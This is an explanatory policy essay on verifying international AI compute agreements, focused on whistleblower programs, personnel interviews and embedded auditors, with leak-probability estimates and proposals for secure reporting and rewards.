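# Whistleblowers, Staff Interviews and Embedded Auditors in the Verification of AI Compute Agreements

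## What does a compute agreement need to have checked?

A compute agreement, usually between states, limits the large-scale use of AI chips or sets conditions on it. AI chips are the processors that companies use to train AI models (training is the long computation that produces a model) and then to run them for users. So far such agreements exist only as proposals. Their proponents focus on computing power, or compute, because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips running for months, and only a few factories make those chips, whereas an algorithm or a dataset fits on a few disks.

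States would make a compute agreement because they fear what advanced AI might do, such as helping terrorists build weapons or escaping human control. A state that holds back alone may gain little safety and lose ground to a rival, so it will want to verify, by gathering evidence, that the rival is holding back too.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) examines one of the simplest rules, that no single training run may use more than an agreed amount of computation. They use this cap as a stand-in for restricting dangerous development itself, which would be the ideal rule but which they think is a poor test case because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough. The cap can limit total operations or operations per second, two of the options in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Suppose it is a total of 10^26 operations,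 which a US executive order for a time used as a reporting threshold (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 20,000 H100s would reach the cap in a little under five months.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, lists other possible rules: required safety tests, halts to the development of a model that poses unmanageable risks, public disclosure of large models and limits on military models. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya imagines a US–China deal under which a model must be on an approved list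 before anyone deploys it, even inside the company that made it. For all of these rules, much of the checking consists of finding out which models, data and code the chips worked on and then testing them.

The verifier is the state or international body that checks compliance. The inspected party, which technical papers call the Prover, is the state or company being checked. Nuclear arms control has had both kinds of verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks on behalf of many states. The hard case is a government that secretly cheats together with its own companies. Cankaya points out that cheating stops being worthwhile for such a government once the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A verifier can therefore tolerate some gaps, provided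 that the cheater cannot rely on them.

### The four checks

Baker and colleagues start from declarations. Whoever owns or uses large numbers of chips reports to the verifier, in confidence, what it has and what it does with it. The chips and workloads in these reports are the declared compute. The checking then splits into four parts, to which this list gives short names:

1. The accuracy check: declared models and outputs came about as claimed. A company might report that a cluster of chips spent the spring answering customers' questions when in fact it was training a new model.
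2. The properties check: declared work has the properties that the rules require. A company might report a training run quite honestly and hope that nobody notices that it went over the cap, or that the finished model lacked an approval.
3. The unreported-use check: known data centers do no large-scale work beyond what their owners declared.
4. The hidden-chips check: nobody holds a large undeclared stock of chips, whether in a secret building, in a closed-off part of a known data center or in small lots across many sites.

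If all four hold, there is nowhere left for a large violation to take place. The logic is that of bookkeeping, and so is the weakness. A cheater needs to get past only one check and will choose the one that is least likely to catch him, so the whole system is about as good as its worst part. If three checks would each catch a violation 95 times in 100 and the last one 20 times in 100, the chance of detection is about 20 percent. (Several small evasions can also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for that, for instance by halving the size of violation that each check has to catch.)

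Random sampling works well for checking declared compute. If a fraction *p* of an operator's records is false and the verifier examines *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. By Cankaya's figures, 3,000 samples are enough to detect a false-record rate of one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence, whatever the size of the data center. But undeclared chips produce no records to sample, so checking for them requires another method.

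### What technology can check so far

Technical verification means checks made through chips, network taps, power sensors or re-run computations. Most proposals combine several of these.

On-chip features are security functions built into the AI chip itself. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can log what the chip computes and sign the log with a secret key. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed secrets into a chip for one agreed program, so that a verifier could test a model without getting a copy. No other method shows the chip's work so directly. However, the inspected party has the chip in its own building and may have helped make it. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which lone researchers on small budgets broke such protections at leading companies. Flaws in silicon are also mostly permanent, and replacing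 four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists on-chip metering and treaty-grade attestation (a chip's signed proof of what it is running) as research and development. In autumn 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant monitoring these methods need does "not yet exist". Cankaya advises the field to stop putting much effort into complex chips that two rival states could both trust.

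A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable, and stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. The strongest version in the 2025 RAND paper would tap the links between individual AI chips, which means redesigning proprietary hardware. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, instead tap every link between the data center and the outside world. Their gateway sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that each match only the original data and do not reveal it. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them for a re-run in a sealed facility. Optical splitters let each side watch what the other side's device sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost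 about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap for arms control, but they have published a specification, not a working machine. The gateway also does not stop secret work inside the building. It makes the results hard to get out, but only if guards or cameras rule out a second cable. Cankaya lists how to install the taps securely and how to power them as open questions.

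The most visible progress has been in power sensors, which measure the electricity that chips draw from outside, using equipment the verifier controls. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work only. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The tests covered only one chip and a very small model, and an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which an inspector then has to investigate. The method also fails without warning if the operator contaminates the reference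 recordings. Adding 18 windows (about a minute and a half) of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold made one kind of hidden training undetectable. Kimpson's remedy is for the verifier to witness the recording, which again requires a person on site.

The evidence is thinner at the scale of a whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use only simulated data to test whether the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run can be detected from a single facility meter. The best disguise they found hid the rhythm in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way.

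A meter alone is a poor check on how much computing took place, which is a separate question from what kind. The energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If declared work could plausibly use between one and two units of energy per operation, an operator who needs only one can use the other for secret work without raising the total above the plausible range. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that an operator could hide at least 41 percent of a machine's declared capacity in this way, and that in the worst case a meter cannot exclude 116 percent. (The figure can pass 100 because secret work may run in a faster number format than the declared work.) When the verifier can also re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the bound falls to 5.9 percent. If those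 ratios carried over to a site with 20,000 chips, the verifier could miss at least 8,200 chips' worth of work with a meter alone, compared with about 1,200 with the additional measures.

The sensors and taps have therefore moved beyond the idea stage since 2025, but they monitor only places that the verifier already knows about. The main proposal for dealing with hidden chips is to track each chip from the factory to its destruction, with inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart think that such inspections could begin at once if states allowed access. Chips already sold are harder to track because nobody kept a full record of them, and even a data center with 5,000 chips may matter, since training can now be spread over many sites. Export controls could provide practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes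 a scheme of random return requests, which require a foreign buyer to send chips back at short notice. A buyer who has passed them on to a smuggler cannot easily do this.

### Three methods that rely on people

Baker and colleagues sort all these checks into six verification layers, each a set of checks that gives evidence of compliance largely independently of the others. Three of the layers are on-chip features, network taps and power sensors. The other three rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret among many people, and building a frontier model typically involves hundreds. Unlike a tap or a meter, a person can have information relevant to any of the four checks, including the one for hidden chips.

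A whistleblower program is a formal set of channels, protections and rewards for insiders who deliberately report violations. Its purpose is to make reporting possible and worth the risk.

In a personnel interview, the verifier questions the inspected party's staff. An interviewee may not want to report anything and may be under orders to lie, but their account can still expose a violation if it contradicts a colleague's or does not match the records.

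An embedded auditor is an outsider stationed inside an organization, with continuing access, who checks compliance with the agreement. The auditor can inspect the racks, logs and loading dock directly instead of relying on what people disclose, deliberately or by accident. This method is not among the six layers. The closest method in the literature is Scher and Thiergart's visiting inspector, who counts chips and then leaves. An embedded evaluator is also an outsider working inside an AI company, but assesses its models and safety practices and need not know how many chips it runs.

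Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a cheater needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie. These methods have never been tried under a compute agreement, so neither team had trial results to draw on. In their study of facility meters, Kimpson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that these methods, unlike a meter, require trust in the operator's own staff. That seems only partly right, since a whistleblower program works if a single well-placed person is honest, and an interviewer can learn something from a liar. But the objection does hold when nobody reports anything, because the verifier cannot tell whether the company is complying or its staff are hiding a violation.

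The sixth layer is national intelligence, which is easy to confuse with the other methods because spies also recruit insiders. Under a compute agreement, the inspected party agrees to let its staff talk to the verifier and to admit the auditor. An intelligence service acts without that consent, and it can intercept messages or break into computers as well as talk to people. Its independence is valuable, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But other states find it hard to check what a spy agency tells them, and spying is hostile by nature. The inspected party can obstruct methods that depend on its consent, but obstruction is at least visible, and an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself.

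A hypothetical case shows how the three methods differ. A state has agreed to the cap of 10^26 operations, and over a year its largest AI company reports 20,000 H100 chips as defective and destroyed. In fact, trucks take the chips to a former warehouse, where a small team starts a training run that will pass the cap in five months. The taps and meters at the declared data centers detect nothing wrong because the run is happening elsewhere. A technician who wired the warehouse might object to the project and report it through the whistleblower program. In an interview, a purchasing manager who did not intend to disclose anything might be unable to explain why the company ordered cooling equipment for a site with no servers. An embedded auditor at one of the declared data centers might ask to see the remains of the destroyed chips and find none.

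## Who would know about a violation, and how likely is one of them to talk?

The training run in the warehouse needs only a small research team, but the project also needs drivers, electricians, suppliers and accountants. Whether human methods detect the project depends on how many of these people know something is wrong and how likely each is to tell the verifier.

### Who knows what

Baker and colleagues list some of the employees who would know about each type of violation. The table below rearranges their list by occupation. Because the list is incomplete, an empty cell means only that they do not mention that group for that violation.

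| Group | False declarations (accuracy and properties checks) | Undeclared work in known data centers (unreported-use check) | Undeclared chips (hidden-chips check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | Those who work on the declared project and can see that the report on it is false | Those who do the secret work, or whose permitted work helps to hide it | Those who do the secret work, or whose permitted work helps to hide it |
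| Officials and managers who order or coordinate the violation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People who defeat the technical checks, if there are any | Yes | Yes | Yes, including those who divert chips or break the locks on them |
| Staff who oversee or manage the cluster | | Yes | |
| Staff who design and set up the cluster | | | Yes |
| Data center builders, maintenance workers and guards | | | Yes |
| Suppliers of chips, energy and other equipment | | | Yes |
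| Finance, procurement and legal staff | | | Yes |

The last column, for hidden chips, has the most entries, which is fortunate because taps and power sensors cannot detect that violation. Far fewer people may know about a false declaration. If a company honestly reports its chips and its training run but fakes the result of one required safety test, perhaps a dozen people need to know.

A cheater who wants to get around the chips' security features needs staff who can find or design flaws in hardware, tamper with chips by hand, or slip an altered design into production. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would by default know of a change to an existing design, because it needs several sign-offs and leaves a paper trail. Few people have these skills. One academic put the number of hardware security researchers in the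 United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students, and thought that only a handful of groups there were very good at attacking hardware. Another counted at least 200 serious researchers in Europe. A verifier might therefore be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to report.

Every technical check that a cheater has to beat brings more people into the secret, even if the check fails to detect the violation. Hiding the chips physically has the same effect. An underwater data center would be hidden from satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and the cheater would have to hire one of them. Spreading chips over many small sites makes each site less conspicuous but requires more accomplices.

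### How many people that is

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers on three AI models from 2023 and 2024. They found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for the first version of Google DeepMind's Gemini. Google's report on a later version, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), lists 3,295, according to *Google Hides Secret Message in Name List of 3295 AI Researchers* (2025) on the technology news site Slashdot.

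Some of that growth may come from giving credit more generously. One Slashdot reader remarked that employers judge researchers by how often others cite them, so everyone wants to be on a paper that will attract citations. Another replied that papers from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have thousands of authors because building and running the detectors takes thousands of people. Both explanations probably apply to AI.

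Chinese companies' reports provide less information. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) list DeepSeek's research and engineering staff but don't give a total. The company also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who used V4 for daily coding, so it has at least that many technical staff, but the survey doesn't show how many people built the model. Both staff lists mark the people who have left. A verifier would want to find them because they still know what they worked on, and the company can no longer dismiss them or read their email.

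None of these totals is the number that matters. They leave out builders, maintenance crews, suppliers and product staff, and the GPT-4 count also omits the Microsoft employees who ran the data centers. On the other hand, they include hundreds of people who would notice nothing. An engineer who improves a model's grasp of Portuguese has no idea whether the company reported its total computation correctly. The relevant number is how many people know enough to report a violation, and a cheater will work hard to keep it low. (Automation of AI research could lower it further.)

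A cheater also has to recruit from a limited pool. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that between a few thousand and tens of millions of people worldwide have relevant skills, depending on whether one counts only technical staff at the leading companies or every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Recruiting is risky because a candidate who declines still knows about the offer and could report it. Scher suggests that police could increase this risk with sting operations in which officers pose as recruiters for a covert project. Honest researchers would then have another reason to report any such offer, since it might be a test.

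### The chance that one of them reports

Suppose *n* people know enough about a violation to report it, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so while it lasts. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with random sampling of records.

| People who know (*n*) | Chance that each reports (*p*) | Chance of at least one report |
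|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% |

The last two rows agree because, when *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*, the expected number of reports. With three expected reports, the chance of at least one is 95 percent, and with 0.3 it is 26 percent. Cutting the number of people who know to a tenth therefore helps a cheater about as much as making each person ten times less likely to talk.

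A cheater can usually lower the risk of exposure with fewer staff cuts by removing the people most likely to report. In a hypothetical project with 300 insiders, ten have serious doubts and each has a 25 percent chance of reporting, while each of the other 290 has a 0.1 percent chance. The chance of at least one report is 96 percent. If the cheater identifies the ten and moves them to other work before they learn anything, that chance drops to 25 percent, and the project loses only one in thirty of its staff.

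People at the edge of the project are harder to select in this way, but they also know less. An electrician may notice that a warehouse has far too much cooling without ever having heard of a compute agreement. For these people, *p* is the chance that they realize what they are looking at, multiplied by the chance that they then report it. If 200 suppliers and tradespeople each have a 5 percent chance of realizing it and, once they do, a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them reports is 39 percent. For a core team of 30 loyal researchers with a 0.1 percent chance each, it is only 3 percent. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why a verifier should not look only at the researchers.

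The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that people decide independently. The staff of a covert project have the same employer, pass the same background checks and are under the same surveillance. If those measures work on one person, they probably work on the next. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the cheater has vetted the whole group so well that nobody will talk, and a 70 percent chance that each person still has the original 1 percent chance of talking. For 300 people, the chance of a report then falls from 95 percent to about 67 percent (0.7 × 95 percent).

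Vetting also lowers the average willingness to report from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, but that explains only a small part of the drop. If 300 people each had an independent 0.7 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would still be 88 percent. The further fall to 67 percent comes from the chance that the whole group stays silent together. For the same reason, adding people barely helps. Even with 3,000 people in the same vetted group, the chance of a report is no more than 70 percent.

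Other things besides vetting could silence everyone at once. If the inspected party can block or alter messages to the verifier, a danger that Baker and colleagues discuss, it doesn't matter how many employees try to send one. Each person may also assume that someone else will report the violation because so many others know about it.

People whom the same vetting does not reach do help, such as a foreign supplier or an employee who left before the checks began. If the 200 suppliers and tradespeople decide independently of the core group, adding them to the example raises the chance of a report from 67 to 80 percent. Either figure could be enough to deter a government with a lot to lose from getting caught, especially as its leaders cannot be sure that their own vetting worked. But both figures depend on the 1 percent, which is so far only an assumption.

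### What exposed secrets suggest

The best-known attempt to estimate such a number from history comes from a physicist who wanted to refute conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long people could have hidden a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. He treats leaks, whether deliberate or accidental, as random events that occur at a steady average rate, and assumes that a single leak is enough to expose the secret. If *N* people know it and each has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

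L = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Here *p* is a yearly rate, not a chance over the whole life of the project.

The formula works only if the number of people who know the secret stays the same. Grimes had also applied it to groups that shrink as members die, and his curves for the chance of exposure in those groups rose and then fell. That cannot be right, because a secret that has come out stays out. In a *Correction* (2016), published a few weeks later, he replaced *tφ* with the integral of *φ*(*t*) over time, which adds up the risk at each moment as the group changes, and the corrected curves only rise. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

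Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance program run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure was at least 50 percent by the time the secret came out, and solved the formula for *p*. The last two columns below show his rates applied to a constant group of 300 people.

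| Secret | People who knew, by Grimes's count | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year | Chance of exposure in 1 year, 300 people | In 5 years, 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 0.12% | 0.6% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 0.13% | 0.6% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 | 6.8% | 30% |

Grimes used the lowest rate to give the conspirators the best chance of secrecy, and still found that a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants would almost certainly have come out within four years. People therefore tend to cite his work as proof that large groups cannot keep secrets. The same rates imply that leaks would be unlikely to expose a covert AI project of 300 people. At the lowest rate, the project could continue for about 42 years before the chance of exposure reached 5 percent. At the highest rate, the chance of exposure during a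 five-month training run is about 3 percent. If the 1 percent in the earlier examples applies to a violation that lasts a year, it is some 40 times Grimes's highest rate and more than 2,000 times his lowest.

Grimes's formula uses *φ* as the average number of leaks per year, but he calculates it as a probability, so it can never exceed 1. This matters little for 300 people, but it means that no group, however large, can have more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in its first year. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the model again with almost the same leak rate but counted time in weeks, which raised the ceiling from one leak a year to one a week. In the 2016 calculation, a plot among drug companies took 3.17 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. In the 2021 calculation, it took 45 weeks. The assumed number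 of plotters had risen from about 714,000 to 887,000, but most of the difference comes from the change of unit.

The rates themselves are a bigger problem. They could be too high because the sample includes only secrets that came out, all three of them, and people who kept their secrets presumably leaked less. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a large secret biological weapons program for years. Grimes acknowledges this bias but thinks his cautious assumptions elsewhere outweigh it. Even for an exposed secret, a single exposure date is weak evidence of the underlying rate. A secret that would last 60 years on average still has about a one in ten chance of coming out within six years.

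The rates may also be too low, because Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people knew. For PRISM he counted the entire NSA staff, and for Tuskegee the present-day officer corps of the whole Public Health Service, although the study mainly involved its much smaller venereal disease division. If he had counted only the 28 FBI agents who worked on microscopic hair analysis, instead of 500 forensic staff, the rate for that case would be 18 times higher.

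He also measures the time until public exposure, not until somebody first speaks up. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Others had raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, before Buxtun's disclosure in 1972. This may be the most useful detail in the paper for a verifier, because it shows that at least one insider was willing to talk long before the public found out, but was writing to the people responsible. A channel to an outside body might have shortened the wait by years.

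It is hard to say which errors are larger. The three estimates differ by a factor of 60, and all come from American institutions whose employees could turn to journalists, courts or Congress. None of these institutions operated under an agreement that invited staff to report to a foreign inspector or belonged to a state that might imprison a leaker's family. The model is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on *p* than for choosing a value of *p*. Anyone who claims that a 300-person project would surely leak has to explain why its staff would be dozens of times more likely to talk than the people in Grimes's cases.

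### What makes people more or less likely to talk

Insiders may talk partly because they think the work is dangerous. Buxtun and Whitehurst both believed their institutions were harming people. Much of the case for a compute agreement is that some AI projects could harm everyone, and a researcher who accepts this has a stronger motive to talk than most leakers. But the same fear can keep people quiet, because someone who believes a rival state is about to build a dangerous system first may see secrecy as a duty.

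The agreement itself would change what people think of the work. Scher expects that if states made certain AI research a crime, the total effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. A covert project would then be harder to staff, but the people who still joined would be unusually committed or unusually afraid to refuse, so *p* might fall along with *n*. Scher also proposes that national leaders publicly call participation a serious offense, even for people following orders, and encourage staff to report it. He cites a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A statement from national leaders would at least make it harder for a manager to present silence as loyalty to the country, although a government that cheats could make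 the statement and privately tell its staff to ignore it.

Loyalty depends partly on whom the project hires, and AI may help with the selection. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay whose author warns that it may not meet readers' standards of rigor, imagines a company that uses AI to do its research and wants to hide how fast it is advancing. The company could use AI to identify likely whistleblowers and keep them off sensitive projects, and to monitor all internal computer use for attempts to report. The essay argues against the common view that hundreds of people cannot keep a secret, particularly at AI companies, where staff do not take secrecy very seriously. That view may well be right about today's companies, but it is a weaker guide to a project that a government has designed from the start to stay hidden.

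Fear discourages reporting, even outside police states. Confidentiality agreements and the disapproval of colleagues may be enough to keep an employee quiet. High pay adds to the pressure because a well-paid engineer has more to lose, and a company can pay partly in shares that employees forfeit if they leave. Whistleblower programs are meant to counter these pressures with protection and rewards. Employees also have to expect that speaking up will achieve something. The essay suggests that outsiders might dismiss an AI researcher's warning as hype, and one commenter added that a company could make this more likely by spreading false leaks.

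Finally, the chance of a report depends on how much each person knows about the project. A cheater who divides the work into compartments reduces *n*, because fewer people can recognize the violation, and leaves the rest with little more than a suspicion. This slows the work, since researchers cannot discuss results with the team next door. It can also fail if the verifier gives employees the information they lack. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has declared about their own work. For example, an engineer who believes that her cluster is doing approved work for customers has nothing to report until she reads in the declaration that the same chips have been idle since March.

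## How would a whistleblower program for a compute agreement work?

An engineer who discovers that her employer's declaration is false needs a safe way to report it. Arms control researchers began planning for such cases in the late 1950s. Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), a study of how to police a ban on major weapons, includes a section on "inspection by the people", in which ordinary citizens would report violations they came across. Two years later, RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) proposed looking for evidence of violations in what people know instead of inspecting sites.

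The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea of citizen reporting after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons should make it every citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international authority, and that each member state should write this into its own law so that reporting would no longer count as treason. As evidence that people would report, he cited a 1958 poll in six countries, in each of which at least half of respondents said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Overall, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said so, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. But all six countries were democracies, only about 1.5 percent of respondents were scientists or engineers, and respondents took no risk by saying yes.

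### How an employee reaches the verifier

Baker and colleagues explain why encrypted messages are not enough to protect whistleblowers against a state that watches its staff. TLS, which secures most websites, scrambles a message between the sender's computer and the site. A VPN sends traffic through an intermediary's server, and Tor passes it through several computers so that none of them has the addresses of both sender and recipient. All three protect a message only once it has left the sender's machine. A camera behind the desk can record the screen, and a back door in the computer can copy every keystroke before it is encrypted. These tools may still work for people whom nobody watches closely, such as an accountant at a company that supplies cooling equipment.

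For everyone else, they suggest in-person visits. The verifier runs a secure office near the company's own, and the agreement requires the company to send relevant employees there at regular intervals. Since they all go, a visit doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. Every visit also lasts the same length of time, because if most people left after 20 minutes and one stayed for two hours, the employer would know whom to suspect.

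*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also recommends regular in-person conversations, because a determined state might block its employees from contacting the verifier. The paper classes whistleblowing among the methods that need little or no access from the suspected country. That fits a technician who has already moved abroad, but holding regular conversations at an office requires a company to send its staff there. The strongest version of the method therefore depends on consent that the inspected party can withdraw.

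The visits need not take much time. If a company has 600 relevant employees and each visits for half an hour twice a year, the verifier needs to hold 600 hours of conversations a year. A single room open six hours a day, 200 days a year, could handle twice that. But TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees, so each would need more than 80 such rooms to see everyone on the same schedule. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit the visits mainly to the most relevant employees, although this would reduce coverage. The verifier would have to choose them carefully, because guards and purchasing clerks may know more about hidden chips than most researchers do.

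When all employees visit the verifier equally often, the visits don't reveal who reported something, but the verifier's follow-up questions may. Suppose the verifier asks about a warehouse that only 30 people know of. The company then has 30 suspects, even if hundreds of employees visited, and only four if the question comes the morning after four of those 30 visited. The verifier could wait until everyone has visited, but with quarterly visits that could take up to three months, which is most of the five months that the training run in the warehouse takes.

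One office that hears from everybody can also combine pieces of evidence that different people hold. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how several Boeing employees had each noticed safety hazards but didn't know about one another, so none of them could give a full account. A clerk who has seen an unusual delivery of chips and an electrician who has wired an unusual building may each think the matter too small to report, but a verifier who talks to both could see the connection.

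The company draws up the list of visitors, so it could leave out the people who know something or send loyal stand-ins. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to notice:

- The verifier compares the visitors with publications and social media profiles.
- It asks questions that someone in that job should be able to answer.
- It checks whether the stated number of employees is normal for the role.
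- Any genuine employee in the group can report that a colleague is missing or that a stranger has taken his place.

Rotblat proposed that scientists' own organizations keep a register of experts and note when one of them changes jobs or stops publishing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did something similar in 1942, when he noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and concluded that the work had become secret. A stop in publishing would be a weaker clue today, because AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves. Job changes would be more useful to the verifier, especially if several specialists left at about the same time and nobody could say where they had gone.

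### What an employee can check and disclose

An employee who reads her employer's declaration may spot a false statement about her own work, but the declaration may also contain secrets that the company doesn't want the verifier to see. Baker and colleagues describe a simple arrangement that uses an ordinary personal computer:

1. The company loads the relevant information onto the computer, such as training code and a record of how it divided its compute among projects.
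2. The verifier takes a hash of the files, the kind of short fingerprint that the network gateway uses, and checks that it matches the company's claims elsewhere. The company therefore can't show its staff a true version and file a false one.
3. The employee reads the parts that concern her own work. A representative of each side stays in the room, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.
4. In her interview, she tells the verifier whether what she read is correct.

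The verifier's representative can confirm that the employee really looked at the files, and the company's representative can confirm that nobody copied them. The company can't see what she reads, which also makes her harder to intimidate. Examining model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, typically takes a whole cluster and would require a different method. The computer is another weak point, because a machine from the company might record what each employee looks at, and a machine from the verifier might keep a copy of the files. The two sides could buy a computer at random from a shop and destroy its disk afterwards.

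The inspected party will also want limits on what its staff may say. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on these limits and publish them. An employee could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look for evidence, but could not hand over models, data or code except through a technology that keeps them confidential. In the warehouse case, a technician could give the address, the approximate number of chips and the month they arrived. That would be enough to start an investigation but of little use to a competitor.

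The two sides would also agree on which questions the verifier may ask. If an inspector pressed an engineer for trade secrets, the engineer could tell her employer, which could complain. But if employers may ask staff what the verifier wanted to know, a hostile employer has a good excuse to question everyone who visited the office, a risk the proposal does not discuss. The agreement could allow companies to collect complaints but forbid them to ask what an employee answered, although a state that is already cheating might ignore that rule too.

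### Rewards and false reports

Most proposals for paying whistleblowers are modeled on the program run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Under a 2010 US law, people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million are entitled to 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. They can report anonymously through a lawyer. According to Scher, the program has paid out more than $2 billion. It awarded about $600 million in 2023 alone, and since no award can exceed 30 percent, the whistleblowers paid that year must have helped bring in at least $2 billion. Wasil and colleagues give the example of three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank settled for $415 million in 2016, and the three received $83 million, or 20 percent.

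Some evidence suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, and 14 percent in other industries. The researchers found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The employees also risked their careers but not their freedom, so the result is a better guide to a law-abiding country with one dishonest company than to a country whose government jails informants.

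The SEC can pay whistleblowers generously because the money comes from offenders' fines. A state that breaks a compute agreement may never pay a fine, so the money would have to come from somewhere else. In 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free award of $1 million, or about $11 million in today's money. Rotblat reports that the accused government would pay the award and get it back if the information turned out to be wrong. A guilty government might refuse to pay, but the parties could deposit the money in advance, when none of them expects to lose it.

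Even a large award may not tempt the best-paid researchers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter about insiders at AI companies, reports that Meta hired one of Apple's AI managers with a pay package worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Rewards would probably have more effect on technicians, drivers and suppliers' staff, for whom a few million dollars would matter much more. They are also the hardest people for a covert project to select for loyalty.

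Rotblat worried that rewards could invite people to make things up. He thought they might be a useful inducement in some cases, but that people should on the whole report out of moral obligation. To discourage false reports, Baker and colleagues would pay only when the verifier can confirm the allegation independently. That removes most of the incentive to lie, but not all if the sums are large. With a reward of $10 million, a false report with a one in 1,000 chance of passing the check is still worth $10,000 on average. A penalty for deliberate lies, which Rotblat also considered, could cancel that gain.

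Paying only for confirmed reports also doesn't spare the verifier the time it takes to check false ones. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, of which more than 14,000 came from two people. A state might organize a flood of false reports to discredit the program, a danger that Rotblat foresaw and that would exist even without rewards. Visits offer some protection because a half-hour conversation twice a year limits how many reports each person can make. An open internet channel would need another way to filter reports.

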